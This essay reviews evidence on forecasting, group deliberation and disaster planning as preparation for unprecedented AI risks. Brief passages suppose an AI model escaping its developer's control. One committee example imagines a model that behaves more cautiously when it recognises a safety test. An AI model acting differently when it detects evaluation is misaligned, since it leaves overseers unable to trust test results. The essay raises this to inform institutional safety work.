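Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week a question was open as untrained people working alone were in the last week. Since questions stayed open for 102 days on average, an institution that listened to superforecasters could have gained weeks of warning. Training had a smaller effect. In *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) found that it improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent a year over the whole tournament, which is still a large gain for less than an hour of training.

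*Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that, two years in a row, the best forecasters did not slip back towards the average, as they would have if they had only been lucky. However, the researchers selected these people and grouped them together at the same time, so we can't tell how much of their lead came from talent and how much from having talented colleagues. The skill was also not completely general. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants, lists political knowledge among the predictors of accuracy, along with cognitive ability and open-mindedness, and most of the questions were about politics.

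The project improved accuracy further by combining forecasts. It gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then moved the average further from 50 percent, so that 70 percent might become 90. Moving the average makes sense when forecasters have different information. If ten people each have a separate good reason to think an event is 70 percent likely, the ten reasons together justify more confidence than any one alone. Superforecasters in teams had already shared what they knew, so their average didn't need this adjustment.

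The 2023 review also reports that more than half of the improvement from training, from teamwork and from the elite teams came from reducing noise, the random scatter in people's judgments. The researchers had expected training to work by reducing biases and teams to work by sharing information. The finding is encouraging for whether the gains carry over to new subjects, because someone who judges consistently should do so on any subject. But reducing noise helps only if the judgments centre on roughly the right answer. If the evidence supports a 30 percent chance and the forecasts centre on 3 percent, removing the scatter will leave every forecaster at 3 percent.

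The questions suited the methods. According to *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, they typically resolved within 12 months. Many concerned fairly common events, such as a leader losing office or a government releasing a prisoner, so forecasters could use past cases to estimate, for example, how often prime ministers fall within six months. The comparisons could be rough. Mellers and colleagues point out that past civil wars are few and differ greatly from one another.

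Forecasting skill also declines as events get further away. In Tetlock's earlier research, expert accuracy fell towards chance for events five years away, although Tarsney (2020) notes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that it stayed significantly above chance. The Good Judgment Project therefore showed that forecasters can have real skill at short-run questions about politics and economics, but it took a separate test to examine whether that skill extends to a new technology over several years.

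### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In March 2022, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risks, because forecasters wait too long to learn whether they were right and it is hard to find short-run events that stand in for the long-run outcome. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, tried a different format in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*). The tournament brought together 89 superforecasters, who had records of accuracy on short-run questions, and 80 domain experts, who had professional knowledge of a subject such as AI, biology or nuclear weapons.

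Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate and new forecasts. The organisers rewarded people for accurate forecasts and for writing arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

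By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how each group did on them. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. The other three AI results in the table are scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The Brier scores are a rough calculation that treats each result as a yes-or-no question and each group's probability as a single forecast.

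| Result that occurred | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' Brier score | Experts' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.65 | 1.24 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.72 | 1.13 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.91 | 1.67 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 1.64 | 1.17 |

Someone who knew nothing and answered 50 percent every time would have scored 0.5. Both groups did worse than that on all four questions, though the experts did less badly.

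The Brier score differs little between a small probability and a very small one. A logarithmic score depends on the ratio between probabilities, so it penalizes the superforecasters more heavily. If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500, which is about 65 times as high. But the results are closely related, since one mistaken belief about the pace of AI would produce all four misses. It is therefore safer to count them as one large mistake than as four.

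The cost of such a mistake to a government depends on the decision it faces. Suppose that preparing for AI at Olympiad level would cost $5 million, and that being unprepared when it arrived would cost $100 million. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of its arrival is above 5 percent. A minister would have prepared if she trusted the experts, but not if she trusted the superforecasters. If preparation cost $20 million, the threshold would be 20 percent. She would not have prepared on either forecast, so the experts' greater accuracy would have made no difference.

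Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The superforecasters lost about 0.47 Brier points per question on the four AI results, but by a rough calculation, doing about 0.055 points better on each of the other 34 questions would have offset that loss.

Both superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about two climate technologies, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

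The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both climate technology and AI, which made them more accurate on climate technology and less accurate on AI. Their expectations may have come from the habits that made them successful. The Good Judgment Project taught some of its forecasters to avoid predicting too much change and others to start from similar past cases. Both are good advice for forecasting governments and borders, which mostly stay as they are. Nobody has shown that these habits caused the misses on AI, but if they did, the forecasters' general skill would have made them less accurate in a field that was changing unusually fast.

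Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. Knowledge and skill did matter, since members of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance between the middle of a group and its bottom 3 percent.

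The correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their views on existential risk were all close to zero. The institute had hoped that accuracy would show whose views to trust. If the most accurate forecasters had mostly been worried about extinction, outsiders would have had a reason to worry too. This is a weak test because only 38 questions have resolved, but more will resolve in 2030. One of them is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

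Months of argument did little to reduce the disagreement between superforecasters and experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the tournament's forecasts as the best available for biological catastrophes, but finds that the two groups disagreed substantially. In a later project with 22 participants, those worried about AI put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent.

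Discussion made the Good Judgment Project's teams more accurate, but they were forecasting events that would be settled within months. Anyone who wrongly expected Berlusconi to stay in office soon learned of the mistake. In 2022 nobody could check whether AI would destroy humanity by 2100, so the best forecasters and the best experts could hear each other's strongest arguments and reasonably keep their own views. The two groups' estimates were very different, so an official who wanted a single number would not have gotten one from them.

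### Whether forecasters have caught up

The 2022 participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT was released. The evidence since then is mixed on whether later forecasters learned from the surprise.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters how AI might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the risk for 2028 at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already done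 so by April 2025. Most participants were therefore wrong by at least five years, and the 1.5 percent estimate was the one that applied.

Forecasters have also erred in the other direction, by overestimating what novices could do with AI. The nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had AI models from mid-2025. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the results. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the group with AI would complete all three core tasks. Only 5.2 percent did, compared with 6.6 percent of the group without it. Superforecasters came closest with a forecast of 16 percent, while virologists expected 40 percent.

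The samples were small and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant, but the result is still a reason not to assume that specialists always do better on technical questions. The virologists knew the laboratory work best but may have been the worst at imagining how beginners would do it. The trial also suggests that scoring high on a written test is different from giving practical help at a laboratory bench, and that forecasters can underestimate the first and overestimate the second.

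The most regular evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public. Superforecasters also take part. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2027. Superforecasters largely agreed. Some doubters pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the problems in 25 years, and that the rules require a wait of at least two years after a solution is published before a prize is awarded.

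LEAP's experts underestimated how quickly AI would improve at programming. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 percent of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader noted that this was five of 15 problems, so some of the jump may be luck.

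By spring 2026 forecasters expected faster AI progress than they had before, but progress was still outpacing their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. One question was how long a software task AI can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and experts and superforecasters expected about 3.5 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

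Superforecasters have changed their minds more than experts have. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will matter by 2040, where credit cards rate a 7 and agriculture a 9, the average superforecaster moved from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months and the average expert from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters now expect AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than experts do. The two groups also give similar odds for some harms. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), superforecasters gave a 70 percent chance, and experts 62 percent, that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Willingness to update is part of general forecasting skill, and these results suggest superforecasters have it. Their views are catching up with those of experts, though both groups still underestimate how fast AI is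 advancing.

The lag matters because, if the experts in the same survey are right, people who underestimate the pace of AI progress will tend to underestimate its danger. The median expert gave a 2 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10 percent if it is rapid.

People who follow AI closely may do better, at least over one year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks at 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, who made forecasts for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40 percent, and the best score was 40.7 percent. They were almost exactly right on a test of machine-learning research and too high on one programming test. On a cybersecurity test they expected 62 percent, and the result was 82 percent.

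These forecasters did worse at predicting developments outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined yearly revenue of $16 billion, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Superforecasters did not answer the same questions, so the results are not a fair comparison of general skill and specific knowledge. They do suggest that people who knew the field and looked only a year ahead could have avoided misses as large as the earlier ones.

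### AI forecasters

If AI systems can forecast as well as the best people, any ministry could have the skill within months, which would help answer the objection that institutional reform is too slow. The forecasts would also be very cheap. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked one system how likely it was that a new project would help halve the rate of colds in the United States by 2040. The system gave a probability of 7 percent, which took five minutes and cost $8. A team of human superforecasters might need weeks and tens of thousands of dollars for a question like this. A second system gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent.

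The main test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute uses to score AI systems' forecasts of real events. Half of the questions come from data series such as stock prices and interest rates, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

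This came sooner than many people had expected. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, starts from a podcast discussion in which the forecaster Nate Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that superforecasters thought AI would beat their ForecastBench score by 2028, while experts said 2030. Many of them added that a win on this test would mean little.

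Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, made that case in *Not So Fast* after the July announcement. It objected that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The AI systems have improved since then and have answered different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The Good Judgment Project's experiments show that teams and updating matter a lot, so the 2024 scores probably understate what superforecasters can do.

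The company's other main objection was that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A forecaster who copies accurate market prices will look skilled without adding any information to them.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested how widely the copying objection applies. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price supplied with the question, and none was clearly more accurate after Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and both beat the price when tested alone. Testing them alone seems reasonable because other people had singled them out before the analysis. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and some mentioned them in their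 reasoning. So the copying objection applies to nearly all the AI systems, but it does not clearly separate the best of them from the best humans.

A different result in Dominus's analysis is more worrying for unprecedented risks. The institute runs its own basic AI models on identical market questions with and without the market price. On ForecastBench's index, where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always says 50 percent scores 50, these models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. They lack the search tools and elaborate instructions of the leading systems, so the leading systems would presumably lose fewer points without the price. But a government that asks about a new danger will often find no active market to consult, and few tests so far have measured how the leading systems do without one.

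Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system predicted US interest-rate decisions as well as the market did and relied heavily on market data. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100 percent, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. The cut happened, but the superforecasters' Brier score was better by only about 0.01. Alexander concludes from the wider evidence that the best humans and the best AI systems are too close to tell apart, with AI perhaps slightly ahead in finance and humans slightly ahead elsewhere.

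### Questions without precedent

A forecaster facing a new danger can still break it into parts that have precedents. Nobody has seen an AI system copy itself out of a laboratory and survive, but companies have often missed security flaws, and governments have often taken weeks to agree on emergency powers. Someone used to finding such comparisons, and to noticing when a scenario depends on several things all happening, will probably make fewer gross errors than someone who is not. COVID-19 offers some support for this. Disease modellers had the specific knowledge, yet a group of practised generalists appears to have made better forecasts on several questions about the pandemic, according to *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*. Although the virus was new, forecasters could draw on earlier epidemics, and case counts gave them daily feedback.

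Officials can also track the accuracy of rival experts' short-run forecasts to decide whom to trust. So far this has worked poorly for existential risk, because the accurate and inaccurate forecasters of 2022 had similar views about it.

Very small probabilities make the problem worse. Suppose one forecaster thinks a certain catastrophe has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year and another thinks 1 percent. The chance of fifty years without a catastrophe would be about 95 percent if the first is right and 60 percent if the second is. After fifty such years, we would have only slightly more reason to believe the first forecaster, although the two estimates differ by a factor of ten and would justify very different spending on prevention.

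Agreement between forecasters is a poor substitute for a track record. Alexander asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to agree to a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They estimated 1 percent and 2.2 percent. He admits that he belongs to a movement working for such a treaty and did not want to believe these estimates. His better reason for doubting them was that the systems' track record is on questions like who will win the next election, and two systems trained in similar ways may make the same mistakes on stranger ones.

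Sometimes it is hard to say what would make a forecast correct. LEAP panellists estimate the chance that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists, because there is no neutral way to settle the matter. An early report presented forecasts of how many panellists would choose a scenario as if they were the chances of the scenario itself. The Forecasting Research Institute revised the report after criticism, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

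Better forecasts would mostly help an institution notice a danger and decide how urgently to act. If superforecasters told a minister there was a 20 percent chance of an AI model escaping within a year, she would have a strong reason to prepare, but she would still need specialists to tell her how.

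## What experiments on groups and deliberation show

An official who receives a good forecast usually takes it to a meeting, where people have to share what they know, weigh it and agree on what to do. Psychologists have run experiments on how groups do this for decades. Some test whether groups that do well on one kind of task also do well on others, which is close to asking whether competence carries over. Others test whether discussion brings the members' knowledge into the decision.

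### Whether groups have a general ability

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for a similar factor in groups. If groups have such a factor, an institution could build good teams before knowing what problems they will face.

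In the first study, 40 groups of three people spent up to five hours on tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgments and negotiating over limited resources. The researchers then used factor analysis to look for a single underlying score that accounted for as much as possible of the differences between groups across all the tasks. Each group finished by playing checkers against a computer, which tested whether the score predicted results on a new task. A second study used 152 groups of two to five people and ended with an architectural design problem.

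One factor accounted for 43 percent of the variation between groups in the first study and 44 percent in the second, while the next factor accounted for only 18 and 20 percent. In the first study, the groups' scores had a correlation of 0.52 with their results at checkers, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

The 43 percent means only that groups that were good at one task were, on average, moderately better at the others. If all pairs of five tasks have the same correlation r, the first factor accounts for (1 + 4r)/5 of the variation, so even five unrelated tasks would give 20 percent. The average correlation in the first study was 0.28, which gives 42 percent.

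Across both studies, a group's score correlated only weakly (0.15) with its members' average intelligence. Groups scored higher when members took more equal turns in conversation and were better at reading emotions from pictures of people's eyes. If equal turns cause better performance, a ministry could improve its committees fairly quickly by changing how they run meetings. But the researchers did not assign groups to take equal turns, so equal turns may not be what raised the scores.

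Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They also suspected that some groups had not tried very hard. Groups that don't try do badly at everything, so scores on different tasks would correlate even if there were no general ability. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that Crede and Howardson had misinterpreted the evidence and that the data did not support the suspicion about effort.

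A much larger analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), then found strong support for the factor. It pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. How the members worked together predicted a group's score best, followed by their individual skill. However, Woolley co-wrote the paper, and Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that it covered only the team's own studies and left out published work by others, most of which disagrees.

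The results seem to depend on who ran the study. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) found that every attempt by Woolley and her associates to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had wholly or partly failed. Most of the studies were too small to be reliable, so both the successes and the failures are weak evidence. Across 857 groups, the average correlation between a group's score and its performance on a separate task was 0.26, half the figure from the checkers test. On the usual statistical assumptions, a group with an above-average score would have about a 58 percent chance of doing better than average on the next task.

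*The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) refines the original team's theory, describing collective intelligence as arising from collective memory, attention and reasoning. Researchers still disagree about how general the ability is. Rowe, Hattie and Munro report that a review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues concluded that a single factor appears only on well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles and numerical reasoning. On tasks that involve planning, conflict or creativity, groups can be good at one thing and poor at another. Deciding what to do about an unfamiliar technology is much more like these tasks than like the well-structured ones. Checkers was new to the groups in the experiment, but it is well structured, with fixed rules and a clear winner.

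### When discussion improves estimates

Even strangers can improve each other's estimates. For *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked 5,180 people at a live event general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They answered alone, agreed on an answer in groups of five, and then answered alone again. The average of the groups' answers was more accurate than the average of everyone's first answers, even when it included only four groups.

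A ministry could copy this cheaply by splitting its advisers into several groups that do not talk to each other. A persuasive adviser who is wrong can then mislead only their own group. But the method works best when someone in the group has a good reason for an estimate, such as remembering roughly how many floors a tall building has, and the others can recognise that the reason is good. Experts and superforecasters who argued for months about human extinction had no easy way to judge each other's reasons, and they did not converge.

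When everyone in a group makes the same mistake because they have all seen the same misleading part of the evidence, they can correct it only by pooling the facts they haven't yet shared, not by averaging their judgments.

### Facts that only one member knows

Psychologists study this problem with "hidden profile" experiments, in which the members of a group together have enough facts to find the best option, but each member's share favours a worse one. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked students in groups of four to choose a student president from three imaginary candidates. The full description of candidate A had eight positive facts and four negative ones, while the descriptions of B and C each had four positive and four negative.

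In one version of the experiment, each student saw all four of A's negative facts but only two of the eight positive ones, a different two for each student. Each also saw all four of B's positive facts but only one of the four negative ones. B therefore looked better than A to each student. Together, the four students had all the facts and could have discovered A's advantage by sharing everything they had read, but they usually chose the candidate most of them had preferred at the start. Memory tests after the discussion indicated that it had preserved their distorted impressions of the candidates.

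Part of the reason is probability. Suppose each of five committee members has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any given fact he or she knows. The chance that at least one member mentions a fact they all know is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. A fact that only one member knows has a 30 percent chance of coming up, and two such facts have only a 9 percent chance of both coming up. People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer, so facts that count against it are even less likely to come up.

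The best summary of the evidence is a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu and colleagues (2012). According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, it found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were scattered among members than when every member had all of them. Larger groups talked for longer but spent more of the discussion on what everyone already knew, so adding members may not solve the problem.

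Paying people to get the answer right doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes gave every fact a numerical rating, so that there could be no disagreement about which candidate was best, and offered money for choosing that candidate. Their groups still did worse than they would have by guessing.

People can have all the relevant facts and still choose badly. In an experiment in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, each participant first received partial information about job candidates, then read the record of a discussion in which the group had exchanged everything. Participants hardly ever found the best candidate. As the paper's title suggests, people judge information partly by whether it fits what they already prefer. Repetition may make this worse. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile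 Tasks* describes how people fail to correct for repetition, so a point that four people make can outweigh an equally good point that one person makes once.

### Why this matters for technical risks

In the student election, each fact was plainly good or bad for a candidate, but technical facts may seem unimportant until someone combines them. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives a better example of this, in which a group must choose where to evacuate. Everyone knows that one town, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that another, beyond a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a school on a hill, so the school looks like the worst choice.

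However, one member knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fourth knows that a huge fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out both the bridge and the tunnel, so the group should take the driveway up to the school. On three tasks of this kind, 12.5 percent of people's choices were right before discussion and 38.5 percent were right afterwards. When people had all the facts from the start, 60.4 percent were right. Discussion helped, but it closed only a little more than half of the gap between people who started with some of the facts and people who started with all of them.

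A committee deciding whether a company may release an AI model could fail in the same way. Suppose every member knows the model passed its safety tests. One specialist also knows that the model behaves more cautiously when it recognises a test, and another knows that the tests all used a format it could easily recognise. Neither fact may seem urgent to the specialist who knows it, but together they mean the test results give little reassurance about how the model will behave in use.

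Real committees have an advantage over the experimental groups, because their members usually know who the specialists are. An experienced chair knows from earlier floods to ask the dam engineer about the dam before the next one. With an unprecedented danger, nobody may know which specialist has the important fact, and the specialist may not know that it is important. A generally competent committee can make a habit of asking everyone what they know, but it also needs some knowledge of the specific hazard to see which answers are related.

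### Whether AI can help groups share what they know

If groups fail because quiet members say too little, a good facilitator should help. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 281 online groups of five. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each member saw only some of the 30 facts, and those facts favoured the wrong city.

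The researchers randomly assigned the groups to one of four conditions. Some got no help, and some saw a message at the start warning that people might have different information. Others had an untrained human volunteer as a facilitator. The rest had OpenAI's GPT-4o, which wrote to the group every 90 seconds, kept track of pros and cons, and often asked silent members by name for their views. The middle column of figures shows how many groups would have chosen the best city if they had simply added up the good and bad facts they had mentioned.

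| Help | Every member contributed a new fact | Facts mentioned favoured the best city | Group chose the best city |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| Message at the start | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| AI facilitator | 61% | 63% | 23% |

The AI facilitator got more people to contribute, and its groups mentioned about three more facts than groups without help. But the groups with the facilitator made no better decisions. The differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance, and a group that picked a city at random would have been right a third of the time.

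The gap between the last two columns suggests that many groups had the facts they needed and still chose badly. Some of the gap may reflect reasonable disagreement, since a person who cares a lot about transport can give some facts more weight than others. But groups' choices were more closely related to what they had said about the wrong city than to what they had said about the best one, which fits the earlier finding that people favour information supporting their first preference.

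Members reported that their discussions were productive and that they had done well. The decision was unanimous in 254 of the 281 groups, although only about a quarter of the groups chose the best city. An institution that judges its committees by members' satisfaction and agreement would have missed this failure.

Groups of AI agents can also fail to share what each agent knows. Li and colleagues gave 65 hidden-profile tasks to groups of agents built from 15 models. A single agent with all the facts was right 80.7 percent of the time, but groups with the facts divided among their members were right only 30.1 percent of the time, and larger groups did worse. The agents could use a fact once another agent had mentioned it, but they rarely tried to find out what the others knew. Models that reasoned better alone did not reliably do better in groups.

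Simple rules for how the agents should communicate substantially improved their results. This is the most encouraging result for people who want to improve institutions in general, because such rules can be written without knowledge of the particular danger. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may need less help. It is less clear whether similar rules would help human committees as much, since facilitation did little for the groups choosing a city.

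### Deliberation about what people want

Some decisions about AI depend on technical facts and on what the public will accept. A deliberative poll is one way to find out what the public will accept. The organisers survey a representative sample of people, give them balanced information, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. In October 2023, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a poll for Meta on how AI chatbots should behave, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. After the discussions, most participants accepted chatbots acting in human-like ways as long as users know they are talking to an AI.

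A government can learn from results like this which rules people would support after thinking about them, but not whether the rules would work. The participants chose between policies for a product that many of them could try at home, and nobody could mark their answers right or wrong. On questions such as whether a model could escape its developer's control, a representative sample would depend on the experts present, who disagree with one another.

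AI can make this kind of deliberation cheaper. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants write their opinions on a political question, and the system drafts a statement that the whole group might endorse. The participants criticise the draft, and the system revises it. Across experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and groups often moved towards a shared position.

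The GPT-4o facilitator took this line of work a step further by joining a live conversation instead of giving people a text to comment on. Its test was also harder, because the researchers knew which city was best. The Habermas Machine produced agreement, which is valuable when people have to live under the same rules. But some groups agreed unanimously on the wrong city, and a government facing a new danger could just as easily agree on a mistaken plan. The UK's COVID-19 inquiry found groupthink in the country's pandemic planning.

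All of these experiments either used questions whose answers the researchers already knew or measured opinions. Most of the groups were small and met for a few minutes or hours, and none faced an unprecedented danger. A ministry has advantages these groups lacked, such as months to think and the power to order more tests. It also has rivalries, career concerns and secrecy rules, any of which may keep a specialist quiet. A government could find out whether the advantages outweigh these obstacles by using the hidden-profile method in its emergency exercises. For example, the organisers of an exercise on an escaped AI model could split a few crucial facts among junior staff and see whether those facts reach the person who has to decide.

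## What disaster and accident research shows

Disaster researchers study organisations in real emergencies, with rivalries and deadlines. For decades they have argued about all-hazards planning, in which a city bases its emergency plans on tasks common to most disasters rather than planning separately for each kind. If floods, explosions and epidemics all require similar work from a government, an unprecedented technology may require some of the same work.

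### The case for general planning

The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli was the best-known advocate of general planning. His Disaster Research Center began its field studies in 1963 and completed more than 500. Quarantelli (1994) reported in *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing* that people behave in much the same way in natural and technological disasters. The same things persuade them to believe a warning and leave home, whether the danger is a cyclone, a chemical spill or radioactive fallout. After either kind of disaster, survivors do most of the early search and rescue, and the less seriously injured tend to get treatment first.

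Quarantelli distinguished demands created by the hazard from demands created by the response. A flood creates a need for sandbags, and a radiation leak creates a need for medical examinations. But any large disaster also brings in many organisations, and someone has to divide up the work, pass on information and keep them out of each other's way. Canadian researchers counted 346 organisations at the site of a huge fire near Nanticoke, Ontario, in 1990. Most of the resulting confusion would have been the same at a flood. Quarantelli thought the problems of managing a response could be even more important than those created by the hazard, and that cities could plan for them in advance because they hardly depend on the type of hazard.

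So several tasks recur in nearly every disaster, but part of each task still depends on the hazard.

| Task | What stays much the same | What depends on the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | What makes people believe a warning and act on it | How to detect the danger, and how early |
| Communication | Getting facts to organisations that have never worked together | Which facts matter |
| Coordination | Dividing work among many organisations | Which organisations to include |
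| Supply | Finding people and equipment and moving them | Whether to send sandbags, antidotes or vaccines |
| Medical care | Spreading patients across hospitals | Treatment, decontamination and isolation |

A government facing an escaped AI model could use much of what it already knows about the middle column, but it would have to learn most of what is in the last column. It might also struggle to find people who could teach it. In the disasters Quarantelli studied, the necessary people and equipment were usually close by, but specialists in a new technology may be scarce everywhere, and many of them may work for the company that caused the problem.

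Quarantelli did not think everyday competence was enough in a disaster. Crews can do harm by doing their normal job well. Firefighters learn to start fighting a fire as fast as they can, but if it involves chemicals they should hold back until they know what is burning. Quarantelli reported that some fire departments had turned minor chemical accidents into major disasters by following their usual standards. Ambulance crews normally rush each patient to hospital, which can overwhelm the nearest emergency room when there are hundreds of patients.

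Yet he also found that most organisations work about as well in a disaster as on an ordinary day, and that very few stop functioning unless they were badly run beforehand. This is some evidence that general competence helps. He thought planners overrate speed, and that finding out what is happening usually matters more than acting at once. If he was right, careful agencies are at less of a disadvantage in an emergency than sceptics suppose, at least when the danger isn't spreading while they investigate.

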